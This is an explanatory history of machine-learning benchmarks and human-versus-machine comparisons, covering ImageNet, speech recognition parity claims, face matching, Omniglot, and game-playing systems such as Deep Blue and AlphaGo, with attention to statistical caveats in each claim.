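LeCun and colleagues published MNIST's test labels along with the digits. The best error rate fell from 0.7% in 1998 to 0.35% in 2010 and below 0.3% by 2012. At that level the test is too small to rank programs, because a program that makes 30 mistakes on 10,000 digits could easily have made 20 or 40 on another 10,000 from the same writers.

PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest that began in 2005, used photographs of 20 kinds of object, such as cars and aeroplanes. Its best-known task was detection, in which a program must draw a box around every object and name it. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box well enough:

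overlap = area the two boxes share ÷ area they cover together > 0.5

A program can find more objects by reporting boxes it is less sure of, but more of its boxes will then be wrong. The contest therefore scored programs by average precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, averaged over different shares of the objects found.

Scores on PASCAL VOC had almost stopped rising by 2012. Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley then combined a convolutional network with an older method of proposing image regions likely to contain objects. This raised the average score to 53.3%, a relative gain of more than 30% over the previous best. By the end of 2015, a much deeper network reached 73.8% on the same test.

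### The plateau in speech recognition

NIST moved its speech tests to harder tasks as the programs improved. IARPA's *Babel Overview* (2011), a briefing from the research agency of the US intelligence services, reproduces NIST's chart of the tests from 1988 on. The early tests used sentences read aloud, with vocabularies of 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 words. Later ones used news broadcasts, telephone conversations and enquiries about air travel. The chart gives human transcription error as 2% to 4%.

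Conversation was the hardest kind of speech to recognise. The main test material was Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which strangers discuss a set topic. Error rates fell in the 1990s but remained far above the human range throughout the 2000s. Part of this plateau may come from changes in NIST's tests, which switched to mobile-phone calls and other new recordings and, after 2004, mostly covered other kinds of speech. But progress on the old task was slow too. In 2011 a standard recogniser still had a word error rate of 23.6% on the Switchboard calls from NIST's 2000 test.

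Speech recognisers cut speech into very short frames. A hidden Markov model represented each word as a sequence of states, which allowed for differences in speaking speed. A Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell curves, estimated how well each frame fitted each state. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) summarised the work of four research groups that had replaced the Gaussian mixture with a deep network. The network took several neighbouring frames at once and gave a probability for each state. The groups kept the hidden Markov model and the language model unchanged.

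| Test | Training speech | Gaussian mixture | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard calls | 309 hours | 23.6% | 16.1% |
| English broadcast news | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% |

The deep network removed about a third of the errors on Switchboard but less than a tenth on the other two tests. The older system for broadcast news was probably more highly tuned, which left less to improve. On Switchboard, a Gaussian mixture trained on 2,000 hours of speech had an error rate of 17.1%, so the deep network did better with less than a sixth of the data. Moore had called for this kind of improvement in 2003, when he argued that researchers needed to learn more from each hour of speech.

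Error rates on Switchboard calls kept falling, and Microsoft reported 5.8% in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). The same system had an error rate of 11.0% on calls between friends and relatives. A later system reached 4.3% on the Switchboard calls, but its developers acknowledged that most of the test speakers also appear in the training data and that they had tuned their settings on the test itself. Error rates for new speakers are therefore probably higher.

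### ImageNet's winners

The ImageNet contest began in 2010 as a much larger version of PASCAL VOC, with 1,000 categories instead of 20. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest's rules and first five years. The organisers collected and labelled new photographs for the test, and a server scored the answers. Each photograph has one official label even if it shows several things, so the main measure is top-5 error, which counts an answer as wrong only if the official label is not among the program's five guesses. For example, a program is not penalised for guessing "table" first and the official label, "teapot", second.

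| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | Hand-designed features, support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe and a partner | Hand-designed features, support vector machines | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | Convolutional networks with 8 layers | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Several convolutional networks | 11.7% |
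| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | Convolutional networks with 22 layers | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | Convolutional networks with up to 152 layers | 3.6% |

AlexNet was the only entry in 2012 to improve on the previous year's winning result. The second-placed team used hand-designed features and had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories for 2011 and another 90 for 2012, so the first three figures are not strictly comparable. But the change doesn't explain AlexNet's lead. On the 2010 test, AlexNet had an error of 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner and 25.7% for the best result published before AlexNet. Luck in the choice of test images doesn't explain the lead either. Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly redrew the images at random and found that AlexNet's error stayed between 16.0% and 16.8% in 99.9%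 of cases.

Some accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3%. A single network had an error of 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five similar networks reduced this to 16.4%. The 15.3% figure comes from adding to that average two networks that the team had first trained on all of ImageNet, which the other teams in the table did not use.

The contest also had a detection task, where the winning score almost doubled from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014. The training set had grown too, so Russakovsky and colleagues tried to separate the effect of more data from that of better methods. Retraining the 2013 winner on the 2014 data raised its score to 26.3%, and the same team's new method reached 32.0% on that data. The added data therefore contributed about four points and the new method nearly six, although, as with Karpathy's digits, the split might differ if the method's effect were measured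 first.

### AlexNet layer by layer

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network with eight layers of weights. The network's input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, represented as 150,528 numbers.

| Layer | Units | Input to each unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters | 11 × 11 pixels in 3 colours |
| 2 | 256 filters | 5 × 5 positions from 48 filters |
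| 3 | 384 filters | 3 × 3 positions from 256 filters |
| 4 | 384 filters | 3 × 3 positions from 192 filters |
| 5 | 256 filters | 3 × 3 positions from 192 filters |
| 6 and 7 | 4,096 units each | The whole previous layer |
| 8 | 1,000 units, one per category | The whole previous layer |

Pooling follows the first, second and fifth layers. The sizes in the table imply that about 96% of the 60 million weights are in the last three layers, while most of the arithmetic is in the first five.

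The hidden units are rectified linear units, which output the weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A sigmoid is nearly flat for large sums, which slows learning there, while a rectified linear unit has a slope of 1 for every positive sum. In a test on small photographs, a four-layer network of these units reached a training error of 25% six times faster than one with tanh units, which flatten out like sigmoids. The team wrote that the older units would not have allowed it to experiment with such large networks.

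The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one graphics card. The team put half of the filters on each of two cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers. Each filter in the second layer therefore takes input from 48 of the first layer's 96 filters.

Overfitting was a serious risk. Each label, one of 1,000, gives about 10 bits of information, so the labels of all 1.2 million photographs give 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit for each weight. To reduce overfitting, the team trained on random patches of each photograph, mirrored half the time, and slightly altered the colours. It also used dropout in the first two fully connected layers, dropping each unit with a probability of one half, which roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

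The researchers also measured what some of the parts contributed, by comparing versions of the network with and without them.

| Part | Reduction in top-1 error | Reduction in top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Two cards with more filters, instead of one | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Response normalisation, which makes neighbouring filters compete | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Pooling over overlapping blocks | 0.4 | 0.3 |
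| Averaging predictions over ten patches of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Altered colours in training | more than 1 | not given |
| Any one of the middle layers | about 2 | not given |

The four top-5 figures add up to 4 points, less than half of AlexNet's 8.7-point lead over the best earlier result on the 2010 test. The team gave no such figures for rectified units, dropout or random patches, which were probably the most important parts. Without the patches, the team would have needed a much smaller network. Such figures may also apply only to the network the researchers measured. Two years later, an Oxford team found that response normalisation made no difference in its deeper network.

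Before 2012, one sceptic told Hinton that the field would believe in neural networks only if they worked on the photographs its own researchers used. AlexNet worked on them in 2012, and the 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, nearly all using convolutional networks. *Academic competitions* (2023) concludes that the contest was a catalyst and test bed for the new methods but did not give rise to them. AlexNet fits this conclusion, since it used convolution and backpropagation, which were already decades old.

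### What GoogLeNet and ResNet added

The next step was to add layers without adding too much computation. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network built from blocks they called Inception. Each block applies filters of several sizes side by side to detect both small and large patterns.

Large filters need many multiplications when they take input from many earlier filters. GoogLeNet therefore first uses 1 by 1 filters to combine the earlier filters' outputs at each position into fewer values. For example, 64 filters of 5 by 5 that take input from 256 earlier filters need 5 × 5 × 256 × 64 = 409,600 multiplications at each position. If the network first reduces the 256 outputs to 32, the two steps together need 8,192 + 51,200 = 59,392, about a seventh as many.

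*The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), a survey of deep learning, reports that GoogLeNet has 7 million weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million. The survey wrongly states that GoogLeNet also needs far less computation than AlexNet. By the survey's own figure, GoogLeNet needs 1.53 billion multiplications per image, about twice AlexNet's 724 million.

Adding still more layers made networks worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained two ordinary convolutional networks and found a top-1 error of 28.5% with 34 layers, against 27.9% with 18. Overfitting could not be the reason, because the deeper network also did worse on its training images. The deeper network would have matched the smaller one if it had copied those 18 layers and its other layers had passed their input on unchanged, but gradient descent failed to find weights that good.

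The researchers' solution was to add the input of each small group of layers to its output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input and F is what the layers compute. To pass the input on unchanged, the layers only have to make F zero, which is easily done by shrinking their weights towards zero. Without the added x, several non-linear layers would have to learn to reproduce their input exactly. Adding x requires no extra weights and almost no extra computation. It reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.0% but hardly changed the 18-layer network's error.

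Residual connections made it possible to train networks of 152 layers. The best single network had a top-5 error of 4.49% on the validation images, and the winning entry combined six networks to reach 3.57% on the test images. Adding more layers did not always help. On a set of 50,000 small training photographs, a network with 1,202 layers got almost every training image right but had a test error of 7.93%, against 6.43% for one with 110 layers. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed the higher error to overfitting. They could not fully explain why deep networks without residual connections train so badly, and training those networks for three times as long did not help.

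### Baidu's extra submissions

Hiding the test answers is less effective if a team can submit many times, because the team can learn a little about the answers from each score. ImageNet's server allowed two submissions a week. In 2015 the organisers found that a team from Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make about 200 submissions in under six months, roughly four times the limit. They barred the team for a year, and Baidu apologised.

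Baidu had reported a top-5 error of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.82%. By a rough calculation, luck alone could produce most of that lead. With 100,000 test images and an error near 4.6%, chance moves a score by about 0.07 points. The best of 200 equally good, independent entries would typically beat their average by 2.7 times that, or almost 0.2 points. Entries from one team are similar to one another, which reduces the advantage, but a team that changes its program in response to each score could gain more. Microsoft's 3.57% later that year was too far ahead for this kind of luck to explain.

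### A new test set for old networks

Even when every team keeps to the limit, a whole field may tune its programs to one test over many years. Researchers also usually developed their networks on ImageNet's validation images, whose labels are public. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new images to find out how much this mattered in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They searched the same photo site for pictures from the same period and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions as ImageNet's original labelers.

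| Network | Top-1 accuracy, original images | Top-1 accuracy, new images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ResNet with 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| Best network tested, from 2018 | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images than on the old ones, and chance could account for only about one point. The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which Recht and colleagues equated with five years of progress. The newest networks lost slightly less than AlexNet, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. If years of tuning to the old images had caused the drop, the newest networks should have lost the most, because researchers had had longer to tune them.

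The researchers concluded that the new images were harder. They knew what share of workers had picked each image as an example of its category, and they made three test sets with different average shares. All the labels were correct, but average accuracy ranged from 2 points above accuracy on the original images to 12 points below it. The researchers used the hardest set for the main comparison, and its average share was also the closest to that of the original images.

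They also gave a simple model of why a harder test can leave the ranking intact. Suppose each network has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. Raising μ lowers every network's accuracy but leaves the order the same. Converting the accuracies in the table back to positions on the curve gives drops of 0.31 for AlexNet, 0.34 for ResNet and 0.36 for the best network. On this scale, the later networks do not lose less than AlexNet, so that part of the case against tuning depends on measuring in percentage points. A nearly equal drop is still what harder images would produce. But as Recht and colleagues acknowledged, tuning that cost every network about the same would look similar.

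In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues found a reason why the new images were harder than their selection shares suggested. Only about ten workers had judged each candidate, so some doubtful pictures got a high share by luck and entered the new test set. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of the original drop of almost 12 unexplained. The networks were therefore less fragile than the first result suggested, and the records up to 2015 look largely sound as a ranking of methods. The absolute accuracies depend much more than the ranking on how people chose the pictures.

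### Wrong labels

The estimated share of wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set, about 6%, is higher than the winning error rate in 2015. A network's error rate can be lower than the share of wrong labels for at least two reasons. When a photograph shows several objects, the network's five guesses may still include the doubtful official label. The network may also have learned the same confusion from the training labels, for example between two similar breeds of dog.

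Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, who made this estimate in 2021, also found 15 wrong labels among MNIST's 10,000 test digits. Wrong labels might therefore account for half the mistakes of a program that makes fewer than 30. The researchers warned that wrong labels can also change rankings, because a large network may learn to reproduce the labellers' errors and so score higher than a smaller network that is right more often.

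Lucas Beyer and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation images in 2020 and allowed each image to have several correct labels. When older networks improved on the original labels, they improved by a similar amount on the new ones. This link was much weaker among the best recent networks. Wrong labels therefore cast little doubt on the fall in the error rate from 28% to 3.6%, but they make later small improvements hard to interpret.

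### ImageNet in 2026

The classification contest ended in 2017 with a winning error of 2.25%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, calls its job as a benchmark "essentially done". Researchers still use the 1,000 categories to compare network designs. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026), which studies designs between convolution and the main operation of Transformers, uses them for its large-scale experiments. A fixed training set is useful for these comparisons, though a lead of a few tenths of a percentage point may reflect the labels as much as the design.

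## Tests of machines against people

Contest scores show how much machines improved, but comparing machines with people requires people to take the same tests. Researchers have arranged such comparisons for speech, photographs, faces, handwriting and games. Each time, they had to decide which people to test, how much practice to allow and whether to count lapses of attention as errors. These choices can change the human score by more than the difference between the human and machine scores.

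### Speech recognition in the 1990s

In *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, Lippmann (1997) gathered the lowest published error rates of people and of machines on six collections of recordings. Some of the results follow, with ratios calculated from them.

| Task | People | Machines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of spoken digits (wrong if any digit is wrong) | 0.009% | 0.72% | 80 |
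| Letters of the alphabet | 1.6% | 5% | 3 |
| Words with little help from context | 2% | 17% | 9 |
| Business news read aloud, good microphone | 0.4% | 6.6% | 17 |
| Business news read aloud, cheap microphone | 0.8% | 24% | 30 |
| Switchboard telephone calls | 4% | 43% | 11 |

The usual summary, that machines made about ten times as many errors as people, rests on flattering figures for both. For the business news, the human figures come from a majority vote of three listeners, which removes most errors caused by lapses of attention. Averaged over all microphones, single listeners got 1.9% of the words wrong, and the majority vote got 0.5% wrong. For the machines, Lippmann took the best recogniser for each collection. Engineers had tuned each one to its own task, so no single program could have produced all the machine figures.

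People were much better than machines at identifying speech sounds, even when meaning could not help them. When experimenters played them nonsense such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive", they missed only 2% of the inserted words. A recogniser's error rate on a 1,000-word naval vocabulary rose from 3.6% to 17% when it could no longer use the likely order of words. People lost this lead when they had to read a picture of the sound's frequencies instead of listening. Trained readers misread 9% of spoken letters, and the best of them misread 5%, the same as the machine.

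Casual speech was a separate difficulty. In one experiment, people held a telephone conversation and later read a transcript of it aloud. A speech recogniser got 52.6% of the words wrong in the conversation and 28.8% in the reading.

Ten years later, machines were still far behind people. Scharenborg (2007), in *Reaching over the gap*, reported that automatic speech recognition was levelling off below human performance, and agreed with Moore that more training data would not bring machines close to it.

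### Why the ratio of errors can mislead

The ratio of machine errors to human errors depends on how hard the test is. In 2013, Meyer's *What's the difference?* tested ten listeners and a standard recogniser on the same kind of material, spoken digits mixed with everyday noise. When the speech was 5 decibels stronger than the noise, the machine made 35 times as many errors as the listeners. At equal strength it made 13 times as many, and when the noise was 5 decibels stronger, only 4 times as many. The ratio fell because the listeners started to make mistakes too, while the machine already got most words wrong and could not get much worse.

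Meyer therefore also measured how much weaker the noise had to be for the machine to match people. Meyer compared the noise levels at which each got half the words right, estimating the human level partly from an earlier study. A recogniser trained on noisy speech needed noise about 10 decibels weaker, or a tenth of the power. One trained only on clean speech needed noise 21 decibels weaker, or less than a hundredth of the power. Newer hand-designed features reduced the 10-decibel gap to about 6. The recogniser was a common reference system, not the best of its time, so these figures overstate the gap that remained in 2013.

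### Microsoft's parity claim and IBM's reply

In 2016 Microsoft announced that its speech recogniser had reached human parity on telephone conversations. To measure human error, the company added the test recordings to the weekly workload of its regular transcription contractor without telling anyone what they were. One person typed each transcript and another corrected it. According to *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, the transcribers were given the same short segments as the machine, each containing only one side of the conversation.

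IBM doubted the human figure and ran its own test, described in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). Three transcribers, chosen for their good past work, each transcribed the recordings, and a senior colleague checked all three versions. The first pass alone took 12 to 14 hours for each hour of speech.

| | Switchboard (strangers) | CallHome (friends and family) |
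|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's recogniser | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, checked | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's three transcribers, checked, average | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| IBM's recogniser | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's lead over the transcribers on Switchboard was 0.1 percentage points, or about 21 words out of some 21,000. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017), by two members of the Microsoft team, found that this difference was not statistically significant. The recogniser matched the transcribers only by combining many networks. Its individual versions had error rates of 6.4% to 7.7% on Switchboard.

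By IBM's figures, its recogniser made slightly more errors on Switchboard calls than two of the three transcribers whose work was checked, and slightly fewer than the third, whose error rate was 5.6%. On CallHome calls, even the least accurate of the three had an error rate of 8.7% before any checking, well below either machine's. Saon and colleagues called parity on CallHome "a distant dream".

Stolcke and Droppo objected that IBM had chosen its best transcriber by the score on the test itself. This gave the humans some of the advantage that Baidu gained from its extra ImageNet submissions, though the average error of the three transcribers was only slightly higher. IBM's transcribers could also hear the whole conversation, which probably helped most on CallHome, where friends mention people and events that a stranger wouldn't know. Using more transcribers or letting them confer would presumably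 lower the human error further, and the task sets no standard for how much effort is fair. IBM's measurement was closer to the best that people can do than Microsoft's, which reflected ordinary professional work.

The companies also disagreed about how much the machines benefited from having trained on 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers. Saon and colleagues thought that the machines had memorised these speakers' speech patterns. Stolcke and Droppo checked the other four speakers. Microsoft's recogniser had an average error of 7.5% on them, instead of 5.9%, but the human transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice, did worse by about the same margin, with 7.7% instead of 6.0%. These four people were apparently harder to understand. With only four speakers, though, the check could easily miss a small benefit from familiar voices.

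Microsoft's work appeared in a journal under a new title, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, with an abstract that described recognisers as "approximating" parity. In 2021 Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel used the phrase "super-human performance" in the title of a paper on conversational speech. Whether such claims hold depends on which figure for human performance is used for comparison.

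### Different mistakes at the same error rate

A word error rate counts every mistake equally. Stolcke and Droppo compared the mistakes made by people and by the machine, and thought them surprisingly similar. Both tended to have trouble with the same speakers, and their mistakes were mostly in short words such as "I", "it" and "and". The main exception was that the machine often mistook "uh", which means "I haven't finished", for "uh-huh", which means "go on".

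In a game at a speech research conference, players saw the correct text of an utterance alongside a human transcript and a machine transcript, and had to pick the human one. They succeeded in 188 of 353 attempts, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, analysed the same transcripts and found that people tended to leave words out, while the machine tended to write wrong ones. On CallHome, the machine omitted about half as many words as the people, but was 80% more likely to get content words such as nouns and verbs wrong. For example, it turned "jazzercise" into "jazz exercise". This difference did not show in the earlier list of common errors, because the most common words in English will top almost any such list.

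People missed more than 13% of the conversational words on CallHome, such as "uh", "mhm" and "well". Mansfield and colleagues point out that listeners still use these words, often without being aware of them, to follow a conversation and to know when to speak. A machine can use only the words it has recognised, so it may need to transcribe better than people do to converse as well as they do.

Even the error rates depend on the counting method. Mansfield and colleagues cleaned up the texts slightly differently, for instance treating "don't" as one word, and got 6.9% for the machine and 7.0% for people on Switchboard. Both figures are 1.1 points higher than Microsoft's, a difference eleven times as large as the lead over people that Microsoft had reported for its machine.

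### People and recognisers in noise

By the 2020s the best recognisers had closed much of the gap with human listeners that Meyer had measured in noise. In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) tested native speakers of British English against two families of recogniser, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, in artificial noise and pub noise. The largest version of Whisper, which was trained on far more speech than anyone hears in a lifetime, did better than the listeners in most conditions and equalled them in pub noise.

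The University of Zurich, where Chodroff works, described the mistakes in its announcement of the study. In difficult conditions, people wrote down fragments of the sentence that were almost always grammatical. Wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish, while Whisper tended to write a complete, fluent sentence but filled the gaps with completely wrong information. Whisper's mistakes are harder for a reader to notice because a fluent sentence, unlike a fragment, doesn't show that anything is missing.

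People also differ greatly from one another. Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, tested three groups of listeners on 40 Arabic sentences in the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. Accuracy here is 100% minus the word error rate.

| Listener | Speech 10 decibels stronger than noise | Noise 10 decibels stronger than speech |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 98% | 85% |
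| Sighted people with normal hearing | 95% | 60% |
| Whisper | 94% | 55% |
| People with hearing loss, without hearing aids | 80% | 25% |

There was no statistically significant difference between Whisper and sighted listeners, but Whisper did far worse than blind listeners and far better than people with hearing loss. The order of the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages, because each group had only 10 to 20 people and some of the published figures contradict one another. For example, sighted listeners in the loudest noise have an error rate of 40% overall, but 32% and 18% on the two types of sentence that make up the test.

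### The two ImageNet annotators

The human score for ImageNet comes mainly from one person, Andrej Karpathy. He used a web page, built by Russakovsky and colleagues, that showed example pictures of all 1,000 categories and let an annotator choose five guesses for each photograph. After practising on 500 images, he labelled 1,500 from the test set at roughly one a minute. His top-5 error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images.

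In February 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error of 4.94% and called it the first result to surpass human-level performance on this test. The human figure is an estimate from a sample, and its standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.051 × 0.949/1,500) ≈ 0.0057

or 0.57 percentage points. Another 1,500 images could easily have given Karpathy an error anywhere between 4.0% and 6.2%. The machine's lead of 0.16 points is less than a third of one standard error, so the comparison does not show which of them was better. To confirm a lead that small, he would have had to label at least 75,000 photographs, which would take more than 1,200 hours at one a minute.

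Microsoft's error rate of 3.57% at the end of 2015 was 2.7 standard errors below Karpathy's, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But this calculation accounts only for the choice of photographs, not the choice of person. Another annotator, who practised on 100 images and labelled 258, had an error rate of 12.0%. Measured against that annotator, machines had passed human performance by 2013, when Clarifai reached 11.7%.

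Karpathy and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of errors. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 37% of Karpathy's mistakes, but only 7% of GoogLeNet's, to categories that are hard to tell apart, such as similar breeds of dog. The contest's 1,000 categories include 120 breeds of dog, which few people can name. Karpathy made another 24% of his mistakes because he did not realise the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet had more trouble with objects that were small or thin in the picture, and with photographs altered with a colour filter. A large part of its advantage therefore came from training on the listed categories. Kaiming He and colleagues acknowledged that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general, since machines still made obvious mistakes on everyday objects.

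In 2020 Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues repeated the comparison with five trained people and with labels that allowed several correct answers. Only the newest networks, from 2020, matched the best of the five people. On categories of objects rather than living things, people were still more accurate than every network. Unlike any of the networks, people also did equally well on the original photographs and on Recht and colleagues' new ones.

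### Matching pairs of faces

Facebook's DeepFace (2014) decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Yaniv Taigman and colleagues trained it on about four million pictures of some 4,000 Facebook users. They tested it on 6,000 pairs of news photographs from the Labeled Faces in the Wild collection. DeepFace judged 97.35% of the pairs correctly, and people had scored 97.53%. The difference of 0.18 points, or 11 pairs, is smaller than the standard error of about 0.2 points.

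The figure for people comes from an earlier study by Neeraj Kumar and colleagues, who cropped the pictures tightly around the face and combined several people's answers for each pair. People scored 99.20% when they saw the whole photographs, and still scored 94.27% with the face blanked out, because they could often judge from hair, clothing and background. "Human-level" therefore meant the level people reach without much of the information they normally use.

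Deciding whether two photographs show the same person is also much easier than finding a person in a crowd. A program that wrongly matches 1% of pairs showing different people will report about 100 false matches if it compares one photograph with photographs of 10,000 strangers. Recognising a friend at a railway station is closer to this kind of search than to judging a single pair.

### Learning a character from one example

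Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum compared how well people and machines learn from very few examples. Their dataset, Omniglot, contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In the main test, reported in *Science* in 2015, a person or program saw one example of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character, drawn by someone else, among 20 characters from its alphabet.

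| | Error |
|---|---|
| Their model | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Convolutional network designed for comparing pairs | 8.0% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 13.5% |

The model represents a character as a small program for drawing it, which specifies the strokes, their parts and how they join. It learned from 30 other alphabets which strokes are common and how much they vary between writers. Given a new character, it works out a likely sequence of strokes, then calculates the probability that someone following that sequence would produce each of the 20 candidates. The model got 13 of the 400 test questions wrong and the ordinary network got 54 wrong, a difference too large to put down to luck. At the human error rate the model would have got 18 wrong, so its lead over people could easily be luck.

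Before the model learned a new character from one example, its designers had trained it on hundreds of other characters, using recordings of the pen's movements, and had built in the assumption that characters consist of pen strokes. The convolutional networks had only the finished pictures. The people tested had years of experience with reading and writing. The experiment shows how much the right prior knowledge can reduce the number of examples needed, as convolution had with digits.

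Later networks did better, depending on the training set and the version of the test. One published in 2017 had an error rate of 1.5% with an enlarged training set. In a review three years after their article, Lake and colleagues noted that other recent networks still had error rates of 7% or more with the original training set, and that many researchers had switched to an easier version of the test in which the 20 choices come from different alphabets. Most of the later networks could only classify characters, while Lake and colleagues' model could also draw new examples of them. Judges who had to tell its drawings from human ones were right only 52% of the time.

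### Deep Blue and Watson

Games offer a clearer comparison because the rules decide who wins. They also show how much a program can achieve with very little recognition. A program can search by working through possible moves and replies, or it can recognise by using a function learned from examples to judge a position from its appearance.

| Program | What it searched | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
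| Deep Blue (1997) | About 126 million chess positions a second | Very little, as people set most of its judgement by hand |
| Watson (2011) | About 200 million pages of text | Old quiz questions, to weigh its evidence |
| Atari player (2015) | Nothing | About 38 days of play for each game |
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | Thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue | 160,000 human games and more than 30 million of its own |

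IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. At the match's average speed, it could examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes. It scored the position at the end of each line of play, then worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best move. Deep Blue's engineers and their chess advisers chose and adjusted most of the roughly 8,000 features, such as the king's safety, that determined the score. They also gave it opening moves drawn from 700,000 games between strong players.

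In its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three. If two players are equally strong, each has an even chance of winning at least two of three games that aren't drawn. The match was therefore weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player, though later chess programs were undoubtedly better than the best human players.

Watson, also from IBM, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. It used each clue to search its stored text, collected hundreds of possible answers and scored each one with more than a hundred methods. It had learned from old clues how much weight to give each score. One processor core would have needed about two hours per clue, so IBM spread the work over thousands of cores to answer in a few seconds.

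The result depended on buzzer speed as well as knowledge. Watson received the clues as electronic text and pressed the button with a mechanical thumb. It was faster and more consistent on the buzzer than its opponents, who often knew the answer too. In the category "U.S. Cities", Watson answered "Toronto", a mistake neither champion was likely to make.

### The Atari player

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues (2015) at DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built a convolutional network to play old Atari video games. The network received only the picture on the screen and the score. It estimated the total future score for each possible joystick movement and usually chose the movement with the highest estimate. It could not look ahead because it had no model of the game. The researchers used the same design and training rules for 49 games.

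They put each result on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%:

score = 100 × (program − random) ÷ (person − random)

The program reached at least 75%, the team's threshold for human level, on 29 of the 49 games. It scored more than 1,000% on Breakout, where the player knocks down a wall with a bat and ball, but 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach the first key. A program that starts with random movements almost never gets that far, so it receives no points to learn from. An average over all the games would hide this failure because a few very high scores would raise it.

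The program also practiced each game for about 38 days, more than 450 times as long as the tester, who had about two hours. But the tester already knew what ladders, keys and skulls are. In 2020 a later DeepMind program, Agent57, passed the human score on all 57 games in an extended set, but it needed far more play. A year later, EfficientZero, by Weirui Ye and colleagues, beat the human score on the typical game in a set of 26 after only two hours of play, partly by learning a model of each game and searching ahead in it.

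The team used the same design for all 49 games but trained a separate network from scratch for each one, so what a network learned on Breakout did not help with any other game.

### AlphaGo

Go is much harder to search than chess. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a Go player about 250. Looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Nobody had written down a good way to score a Go position either.

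David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind treated the Go board as a 19-by-19 image. They trained a 13-layer convolutional network on about 30 million positions from 160,000 human games, with the player's next move as the correct label. This is the same kind of pattern recognition as reading digits, but with up to 361 categories instead of ten. The network correctly predicted 57% of the moves in games left out of its training.

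The network then played against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its weights to make winning moves more likely. Finally, the team trained another network to estimate who would win from a given position. When trained on positions from the human games, this network memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game are almost identical and share the same result. The team therefore generated 30 million new games by self-play and took one position from each.

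During a match, AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search. The move-predicting network suggested which moves to try, so the search could skip most of the roughly 250 legal moves in a typical position. AlphaGo evaluated the positions it reached by averaging the other network's estimate of who would win with the result of a quick simulated game.

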